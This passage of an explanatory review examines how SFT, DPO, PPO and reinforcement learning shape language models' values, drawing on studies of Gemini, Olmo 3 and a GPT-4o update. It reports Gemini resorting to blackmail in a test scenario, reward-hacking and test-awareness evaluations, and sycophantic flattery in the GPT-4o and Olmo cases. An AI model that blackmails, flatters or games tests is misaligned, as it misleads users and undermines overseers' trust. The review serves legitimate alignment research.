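| The same, then SFT on safe responses from SafeRLHF | 71.8% | 99.6% |

The additional SFT improved DPO's result by 16.4 percentage points and PPO's by 0.1. DPO's result rose to 80.8% when the researchers removed pairs with two unsafe responses, and to 95.8% when they also removed pairs with two safe responses. PPO's lead over DPO shrank from about 44 points in the first row of the table to less than 4 points after all the changes to DPO's data and starting model. But removing the pairs with two safe responses made the DPO model considerably less helpful, because those pairs were the ones labelled for helpfulness.

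### The same loss with different responses

PPO and DPO differ both in their losses and in where their training responses come from, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss for offline and online training: IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. The offline version trained on the responses in a fixed dataset. The online version trained on new responses from the current model, and a preference model trained on that same dataset labelled them.

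The team compared models at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, so that neither version could score higher just by moving further from it. The online version generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena data, though its advantage was smaller on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Tuning probably does not explain the advantage, because the researchers tried many settings for the offline version and used one fixed set for the online version.

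In both versions, quality rose at first and then fell as the model moved further from its starting point. This fall, called over-optimisation, is one reason for the penalty. A weaker penalty therefore allows more change but doesn't guarantee improvement.

The reason for the online advantage is less clear. Raheja and Pochhi say PPO does better on data with little variety because it depends less on coverage. Tang and colleagues found that neither coverage nor the quality of the offline responses convincingly explained the gap. Offline training reliably improved when it used responses close to those the SFT model would write.

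They also found that offline training made models better at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at writing good ones. This is another reason to be careful with Buyl and colleagues' finding that RLHF hardly changed which responses a model picked.

### Curating the pairs

Later work has paid more attention to which pairs to keep. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public datasets: the preference data for Tulu 3, UltraFeedback, a HelpSteer dataset, a mixture called ORPO and a set of coding pairs. They trained eight models with DPO at identical settings and averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average was 50.1 after SFT and between 50.2 and 54.0 after DPO, depending on the dataset. The Tulu 3 data gave the highest average.

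The team also scored every response with a reward model that hadn't been used to label the data. In four of the five datasets, its scores matched the label in 70–80% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues treat the remaining 20–30% as possible mislabelling, and say that some of these pairs may contain nearly identical responses. But a mismatch doesn't show that the label is wrong, because people's preferences differ. Human annotators of HelpSteer2 favoured different responses in 24% of pairs, so a mismatch rate of 20–30% is unsurprising even if every label reflects the labeller's actual preference.

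The researchers then combined the datasets into a mixture called UltraMix, keeping mainly pairs with well-written prompts and labels that matched the reward model's scores. Their first version, with 170,000 pairs, did worse than the Tulu 3 data on coding and instruction following. They added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 more to strengthen instruction following and reasoning. The final mixture was 30% smaller than the Tulu 3 data, but all eight models averaged 1.1 to 2.5 points higher when trained on it.

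This is good evidence that selection can matter more than size, although the gain may be somewhat inflated because the team adjusted the mixture after seeing results on the same benchmarks. The paper's title claims more than its experiments can show, since they used only DPO and so can't compare the effect of data with that of an algorithm. The filter could also do harm if the aim were to teach values, because removing pairs whose labels disagree with the reward model can remove evidence of annotators' minority views.

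### The chosen response or the gap

Some preference pairs may be better than others because their chosen responses are good, or because the two responses differ in quality. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, using the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tulu 3. They rated several responses to each prompt with a reward model, then built pairs to set how good the chosen response was and how far the rejected one fell below it. They mainly measured results with AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a model's answers with a baseline's, with an adjustment for length.

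| What changed | What stayed the same | Rise in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, large gap | Size of the gap, approximately | 8.7 |
| Better chosen responses, small gap | Size of the gap, approximately | 7.1 |
| Gap widened from 1.92 to 3.54 | Chosen responses | 1.4 |
| Gap widened from 1.34 to 4.51 | Chosen responses | 0.8 |

They conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most. The last two rows are the cleanest test of the gap between chosen and rejected responses, since only the rejected responses differ.

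*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than its own. In the simplest test, the researchers counted sections with bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally averaged 5.9 per answer, and they trained it on answers with two or three.

| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
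|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model down towards the examples, while DPO moved it far past them. The last row directly supports the data explanation, because DPO left the number of sections almost unchanged when the two responses didn't differ in it. A small but perfectly consistent difference between the responses was enough to make the model turn nearly every word into a heading.

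The idea also worked on more useful abilities. Geng and colleagues trained the same Tulu 3 SFT model on pairs whose chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and whose rejected responses came from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. On 11 benchmarks, the resulting model matched the official Tulu 3 model, whose preference data relied on much larger models and about \$10,000 of GPT-4o judgements. The Qwen pairs in the Olmo 3 data follow the same principle.

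A formula from Pan and colleagues helps explain how a model can overshoot its examples. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently, the model that minimises DPO's loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the frequencies of response $y$ among the chosen and the rejected responses. Suppose a trait appears in 30% of the reference model's responses, 30% of the rejected ones and 40% of the chosen ones, and the responses differ in nothing else. The trained model then shows the trait 40% of the time at β = 1, matching the chosen responses, and 97% of the time at β = 0.1. Pan and colleagues cite the β = 1 case as a reason not to expect a model much better than its chosen responses, but at the lower values of β in common use, the formula predicts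 that the model will exceed them by a wide margin.

They also prove that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if it never appears in the data. This can't hold in general for neural networks, because different responses share the same parameters. No answer in Geng and colleagues' pairs had more than three sections, but the trained model wrote answers with about 81 sections.

The two papers agree that weak pairs can help but disagree about what to improve next. Even the weakest UltraFeedback pairs that Pan and colleagues tried raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.7% to 21.3%. According to Geng and colleagues, the chosen response only needs to be nearly as good as the model's own, and above that threshold the size of the gap between chosen and rejected responses matters most. Pan and colleagues found that widening this gap added little.

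The results probably conflict partly because the studies tested different ranges of gaps. The smallest average gap in Pan and colleagues' controlled test was 1.34, which under Bradley-Terry corresponds to a preference of about 79%, so the labels were already fairly clear. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested smaller gaps. They drew 200 responses per prompt from the model itself, scored them and paired responses from different points in the score distribution. With the chosen response two standard deviations above the mean, one of their Llama models reached a win rate of 34.6% when the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, and 48.2% when it was two below. But using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one was usually less effective. A wider gap seems to help a lot when the responses are nearly equal, and little or not at all once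 they clearly differ.

For contested stances, "quality of the chosen response" has no obvious meaning, because neither side of the abortion debate is better in the way that a correct proof is better than an incorrect one. That leaves the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and the direction of that gap. Safety is more like quality, and the level of the chosen response can matter there, as Sun and colleagues suspected with HH-RLHF's harmlessness data. But the test with bold headings shows that training on chosen responses below the model's own level doesn't always lower that level.

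### Why the credit can't be divided

Suppose two teams want to know how much of a model's improvement comes from the data and how much from the algorithm. The scores below are invented.

| | Ordinary pairs | Better pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50 | 60 |
| PPO | 52 | 72 |

Both teams measured correctly, but they reached different conclusions because they started from different combinations of data and algorithm. The first team starts from DPO on ordinary pairs and changes one thing at a time. Better pairs add 10 points and PPO adds 2, so the team reports that data matter five times as much as the algorithm. The second team starts from the best combination, PPO on better pairs, and reverses one change at a time. Returning to ordinary pairs lowers the score by 20 points and returning to DPO lowers it by 12, so this team reports that data matter less than twice as much.

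The whole improvement is 22 points. Better pairs alone account for 10 and PPO alone for 2. The other 10 points appear only when both are present:

$$(72-60)-(52-50)=10$$

This is an interaction, and the scores don't show whether it is due to the data or the algorithm. Real results contain interactions too. When Pan and colleagues replaced some of the rejected responses with the model's own, which then made up 10% of the data, the win rate rose by 4.9 points when the chosen responses were good and by 1.9 points when they were poor.

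The measured size of each effect also depends on which datasets and algorithms a study includes. DPO's average varied by 6.3 points across the five datasets that Ivison and colleagues used with both algorithms, but by 9.5 points across all 14 datasets, because a later Chatbot Arena dataset did even worse than the first. Adding that dataset made data look more important. Similarly, including the basic version of PPO from Xu and colleagues' programming test would make the algorithm look more important.

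On-policy methods blur the distinction between dataset and algorithm because they produce part of their own training data. Xu and colleagues also tried an iterative form of DPO. In each round, the model wrote new responses, a reward model labelled them, and DPO trained the model on the labelled responses. The updated model became the reference model for the next round. The share of safe answers reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, compared with 71.8% for ordinary DPO from the same starting model. This closed almost the entire gap with PPO on safety without changing DPO's loss. Whether the gain is due to the data or the algorithm depends on whether generating the new responses counts as part of the algorithm.

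## Stage-by-stage observation of released models

Developers of released models usually change both the data and the algorithm from one training stage to the next, and often the purpose of the training as well. Comparing a model before and after a stage therefore shows when its values changed but not why. Such comparisons are more realistic than small experiments because people use these models and developers put more data and tuning into them than most research groups can afford.

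### Gemini after SFT alone

The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind looked into which stages give Gemini, the company's main model family, its safety-related behaviour. For an informal research update in 2026, the team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT, using Gemini's own data mixture. It then compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. There were four sets of tests, mostly graded by language models:

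- Alignment dilemmas: how often the model made the wrong decision, and how often it recognised that it was in a test.
- Safety: how often it answered harmful prompts unsafely, and how often it refused harmless prompts that only looked harmful.
- Reward hacking: how often it cheated when asked to optimise the solution to a programming problem, with a timing script it couldn't edit.
- Ordinary use: how often various unwanted behaviours appeared in its responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

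The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly throughout. The team hadn't expected this, and concluded that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pretraining and SFT together. They caution against applying this conclusion to other model families and note that future Gemini versions may differ. They also warn that many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts are probably false positives. If the graders made the same mistakes about both models, the two would look more alike than they are.

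The result fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that SFT can quickly set the stances of much smaller models. But similar scores don't show that the later stages couldn't change Gemini's values. The update doesn't describe the rewards used in those stages, and if they mostly concerned mathematics and coding, there would be little reason to expect the values to change.

### Why filtering SFT data often fails

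Google DeepMind's team reports in a follow-up that when SFT gives a model an unwanted trait, removing the examples that show the trait often works surprisingly poorly. The team studied three traits of Gemini: doubting that the year is really 2026, resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario, and expressing negative emotion when users repeatedly say it is wrong.

The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, changing only the teacher, the model that had written the responses. With responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model showed both the date confusion and the blackmail. Both traits largely disappeared with the original Olmo responses, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The teacher therefore mattered more for these traits than the prompts did.

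They then treated a small set of prompts differently. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where either teacher's response mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either response involved role-play.

| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo data | Present |
| Olmo data | Gemini's | Absent |
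| None, prompts removed | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

Replacing the responses gives the model examples of a different behaviour, but if they are only removed, the model still seems to learn the trait from related behaviour elsewhere in the data. The researchers don't know exactly how. The remaining examples may contain mild versions of the trait, or the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it is supposed to be and adopt the trait as part of that character.

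The selected examples can transmit a trait without showing it. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, so ordinary role-play can pass the behaviour on. Using Gemini's responses for just 89 safety-dataset prompts that one of the teachers had refused was enough to increase blackmail. A reader checking those examples for blackmail would have had little reason to remove them.

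These results are preliminary, and date confusion is hardly a value. Negative emotion, by contrast, depended more on the prompts than on the teacher. Still, the results are a reason not to rely too much on filters. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, removed reasoning examples that reflected Chinese political values from Olmo 3's SFT data. That removes the visible cases, but a related tendency could remain in the teacher's other responses.

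### Whether SFT examples carry earlier preferences

If SFT can pass a teacher's traits to a student, it might also pass on traits the teacher acquired during preference fine-tuning. Developers often use preference-tuned models as teachers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a failed ChatGPT update, describes SFT on ideal responses from "humans or existing models". Bhatia and colleagues trained on answers from GPT-3.5 and attribute their models' neutrality to GPT-3.5. An "SFT-only" model may therefore already have some traits that come from another model's preference fine-tuning.

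This is an inference, since none of these studies compared a teacher before and after preference fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's team comes closest when it notes that a behaviour is easier to pass on once a teacher has it, for example through reinforcement learning. But the teachers in its experiment also differed in pretraining and in many other ways. A better test would have two versions of one teacher, saved before and after preference fine-tuning, answer the same prompts. Each set of answers would then be used to train a separate copy of the same student.

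If the inference is right, the Gemini comparison is weaker evidence about preference data than it seems. Preferences could have shaped the teacher's responses, and the model could then have learned to imitate those responses through SFT, leaving little for later stages to add.

### Olmo 3's values at each stage

Olmo 3 is easier to study because its developers published the data and a copy of the model from each stage. Sun and colleagues followed Olmo 3 7B Instruct from pretraining through SFT on reasoning examples, SFT on instruction-following examples, DPO and reinforcement learning. After each stage, they ranked 265 values using 43,960 queries that each set two values against each other.

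1. For each query, Claude Opus 4 wrote 14 sample responses, ranging from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each of the two values.
2. A judge model used these samples to place Olmo's answer on a scale from 0 to 6 for each value.
3. The value with the higher position won the contest.
4. A Bradley-Terry model turned the wins and losses into a score for each value, just as it turns choices between responses into rewards.

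Suppose a teacher asks for help copying a textbook for students who can't afford it. If Olmo's answer scores 5 for access to education and 1 for intellectual property, that counts as one contest, won by access to education. Each value had about 330 contests on average. The ranking is relative, so a value can fall because others rose, even if the model expresses it as often as before.

The ranking changed markedly during instruction SFT and again during DPO, less during SFT on reasoning examples, and least during reinforcement learning. Safety-related values, such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma, rose during SFT, which included examples made for safety training. They fell during DPO, while values such as luxury and sexual freedom rose. Most of the change in DPO reflected fewer refusals. But even when the queries were rewritten to avoid refusals, the changes in value scores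 were still somewhat related to how often a value had originally led to refusal. A broader shift away from caution may therefore have accompanied the drop in refusals.

The design of the DPO data makes this result less surprising. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report that the data include about 125,000 pairs in which a large Qwen model's response is preferred to a small one's, another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. If the small Qwen model refused a request and the large one complied, the pair would favour compliance even though no one had decided that it should.

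These pairs weren't mainly meant to teach values either, yet Olmo's values changed during the DPO stage. In describing that stage for the reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues write that earlier work used preference tuning mainly to align models with human values, whereas they use it to improve capability.

Their own safety scores, averaged over several tests, show a different pattern from the value rankings:

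| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

For the 7B Instruct model, the safety score hardly changed during DPO and fell during reinforcement learning, whereas Sun and colleagues found that safety-related values changed more during DPO. The two measures can disagree because a safety average can stay level if a model refuses fewer harmful requests but also fewer harmless ones, and because the value queries include many requests that a safety test would leave out.

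Sun and colleagues suggest that values changed little during reinforcement learning because Olmo was rewarded only for answers that a program can verify. This may be part of the reason, but at least for the reasoning models, a language model also graded open-ended chat, and its grades could have favoured some values over others.

### The GPT-4o update

Reinforcement learning can have a much more visible effect when its reward favours a change in behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

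The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

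Changing the weights on the reward signals can reverse what training rewards. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.9 on the main signal and 0.1 on feedback, the frank answer leads by 0.7 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. The same algorithm, with the same penalty for moving away from the reference model, would then push the model toward flattery.

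Thumbs ratings each judge a single response rather than comparing two, as preference pairs do. The effect of user feedback also can't be isolated in this case, because OpenAI changed the handling of memory and newer data in the same update and published no figures for each change. But if OpenAI's explanation is broadly right, changing the rewards changed the behaviour of a large production model, and the training algorithm didn't prevent it.

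OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the deployment tests specifically measured sycophancy. Similar scores for Gemini likewise can't rule out a change in something the tests don't cover.

### Value biases in reward models

User feedback is one source of the values in a reward. Another is the existing language model that developers usually build the reward model from, which may already lean towards some values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts, half of them positive, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half negative, asking for the worst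 thing instead. For each prompt, they had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

The analysis focused on two groups of words from psychology. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", while communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family". For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for negative prompts. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap divided by the typical spread) of 0.40 to 0.43.

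| Base model | Communion words in the top ten | Agency words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 5 | 0 |
| Llama | 3.67 | 2.33 |

These are averages over the reward models in each family. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning.

To rule out differences in preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from one small Llama model and one small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. They also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, and needed roughly 100,000 to remove most of the gap. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs.

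This can still fit the data explanation, because pairs that rarely differ in agency or communion provide little direct signal for changing an existing lean. Christian and colleagues didn't measure how much their pairs differed in this way, so the pairs may have contained a signal that the training was too weak to use. They trained only a small set of added weights, and training the whole model might have closed the gap sooner.

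In RLHF with PPO, pretraining can therefore affect the result through both the model that PPO trains and the reward model that scores its responses. Lowering β would weaken the pull toward the starting model but strengthen the influence of any bias in the reward model. Christian and colleagues didn't train chatbots with these reward models, so the size of the effect on longer answers is unknown.

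### Why Gemini and Olmo may differ

Google DeepMind found little difference after SFT, while Sun and colleagues found a marked one. The data may explain this, because half of Olmo's DPO pairs came from two models of very different size, which may have differed in much more than ability. The algorithms may matter too. After SFT, Olmo's values changed most during DPO, which used many responses from other models, and least during reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own responses. Reinforcement learning is also the stage after SFT that Google DeepMind names for Gemini.

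The measures also differ. Google DeepMind compared rates of behaviour, whereas a ranking of 265 values can change even if every shift is small. Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Huang and Cai (2026) found this in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, when they tested 741 saved copies of models from 30 training histories. They inserted a verdict on a moral question as if the model had given it, then measured how much more often the model changed the verdict after the user disagreed than after a neutral message.

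In most of these histories, models already yielded to users before post-training, and the average change by release was modest. But SFT and DPO largely determined which questions a released model yielded on most. In one account, the narrator gives cookies containing peanuts to a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed with the model's verdict, the chance of a reversal rose from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own chat model, although both came from the same pretrained Llama. Similarly, two versions of Gemini could have the same average but fail on different prompts.

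Developers' aims may also make values look more stable than training alone would. A company that wants a safe product can test several versions and reject those that have become less safe. The released model would then resemble the SFT model partly because of this selection, even if some rejected versions had changed a lot. Olmo's developers also selected versions by test results, but they used DPO largely to improve ability.

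The measured effect of a stage also depends on the order of the stages. Suppose SFT on safety examples and preference fine-tuning on safety pairs could each alone raise a model's rate of safe refusal from 50% to 90%. If SFT comes first, it is credited with 40 points, and preference fine-tuning can add at most 10. If the order is reversed, preference fine-tuning is credited with the 40 points. Huang and Cai acknowledge that they can tell at which stage a change appears but can't isolate its cause, because data, objectives, training length and model size change together.

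### Different training runs from one SFT model

Researchers can avoid this problem by starting several training runs from the same SFT model. Blank and colleagues did this to explain why Olmo 3 7B became more sycophantic during DPO. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways. The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time and the DPO model 32%. Reinforcement learning left the rate about the same.

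The DPO data contained no obvious examples of sycophancy. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs had a user correcting a fact, and those corrections were typically justified. According to a language model judge, chosen responses were no more likely to agree with the user than rejected ones. But in the sycophancy test, Qwen3 32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. The researchers therefore changed the training and compared the results.

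| Training from the same SFT model | Rate of giving in to challenges |
|---|---|
| No further training | 12% |
| DPO, Qwen3 32B chosen over 0.6B | 35% |
| DPO, same pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT on all the chosen responses | Less than half of the full DPO increase |
| Six other methods that use chosen and rejected responses | At or above the full DPO rate |

Swapping the labels reversed the effect, which is strong evidence that the contrast between the two teachers caused it. Across 15 DPO runs with different pairs of teachers, the ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate.

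The objective matters too, since SFT on the chosen responses had a much smaller effect. But the penalty for moving away from the reference model wasn't decisive, since SimPO, one of the six other methods, has no such penalty and moved Olmo at least as far as DPO did. This makes it more likely that the low learning rate explains SimPO's small effect on stances in the experiment by Bhatia and colleagues.

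Filtering failed here too. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs using Xiao and Aranguri's method, which had reduced harmful responses in an earlier Olmo model, but sycophancy didn't fall. About 75,000 random Qwen pairs were enough to reproduce the full effect, so the signal seems to be spread thinly across the data. An audit that compares the visible values in each pair could easily miss it.

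Part of the student's increase in sycophancy may be a greater tendency to obey the latest message, learned from the teacher, rather than sycophancy in the usual sense. Some of the challenges are instructions, such as telling the model to correct itself immediately. A small model that ignores the second message and repeats its answer would count as less sycophantic than one that follows instructions well.
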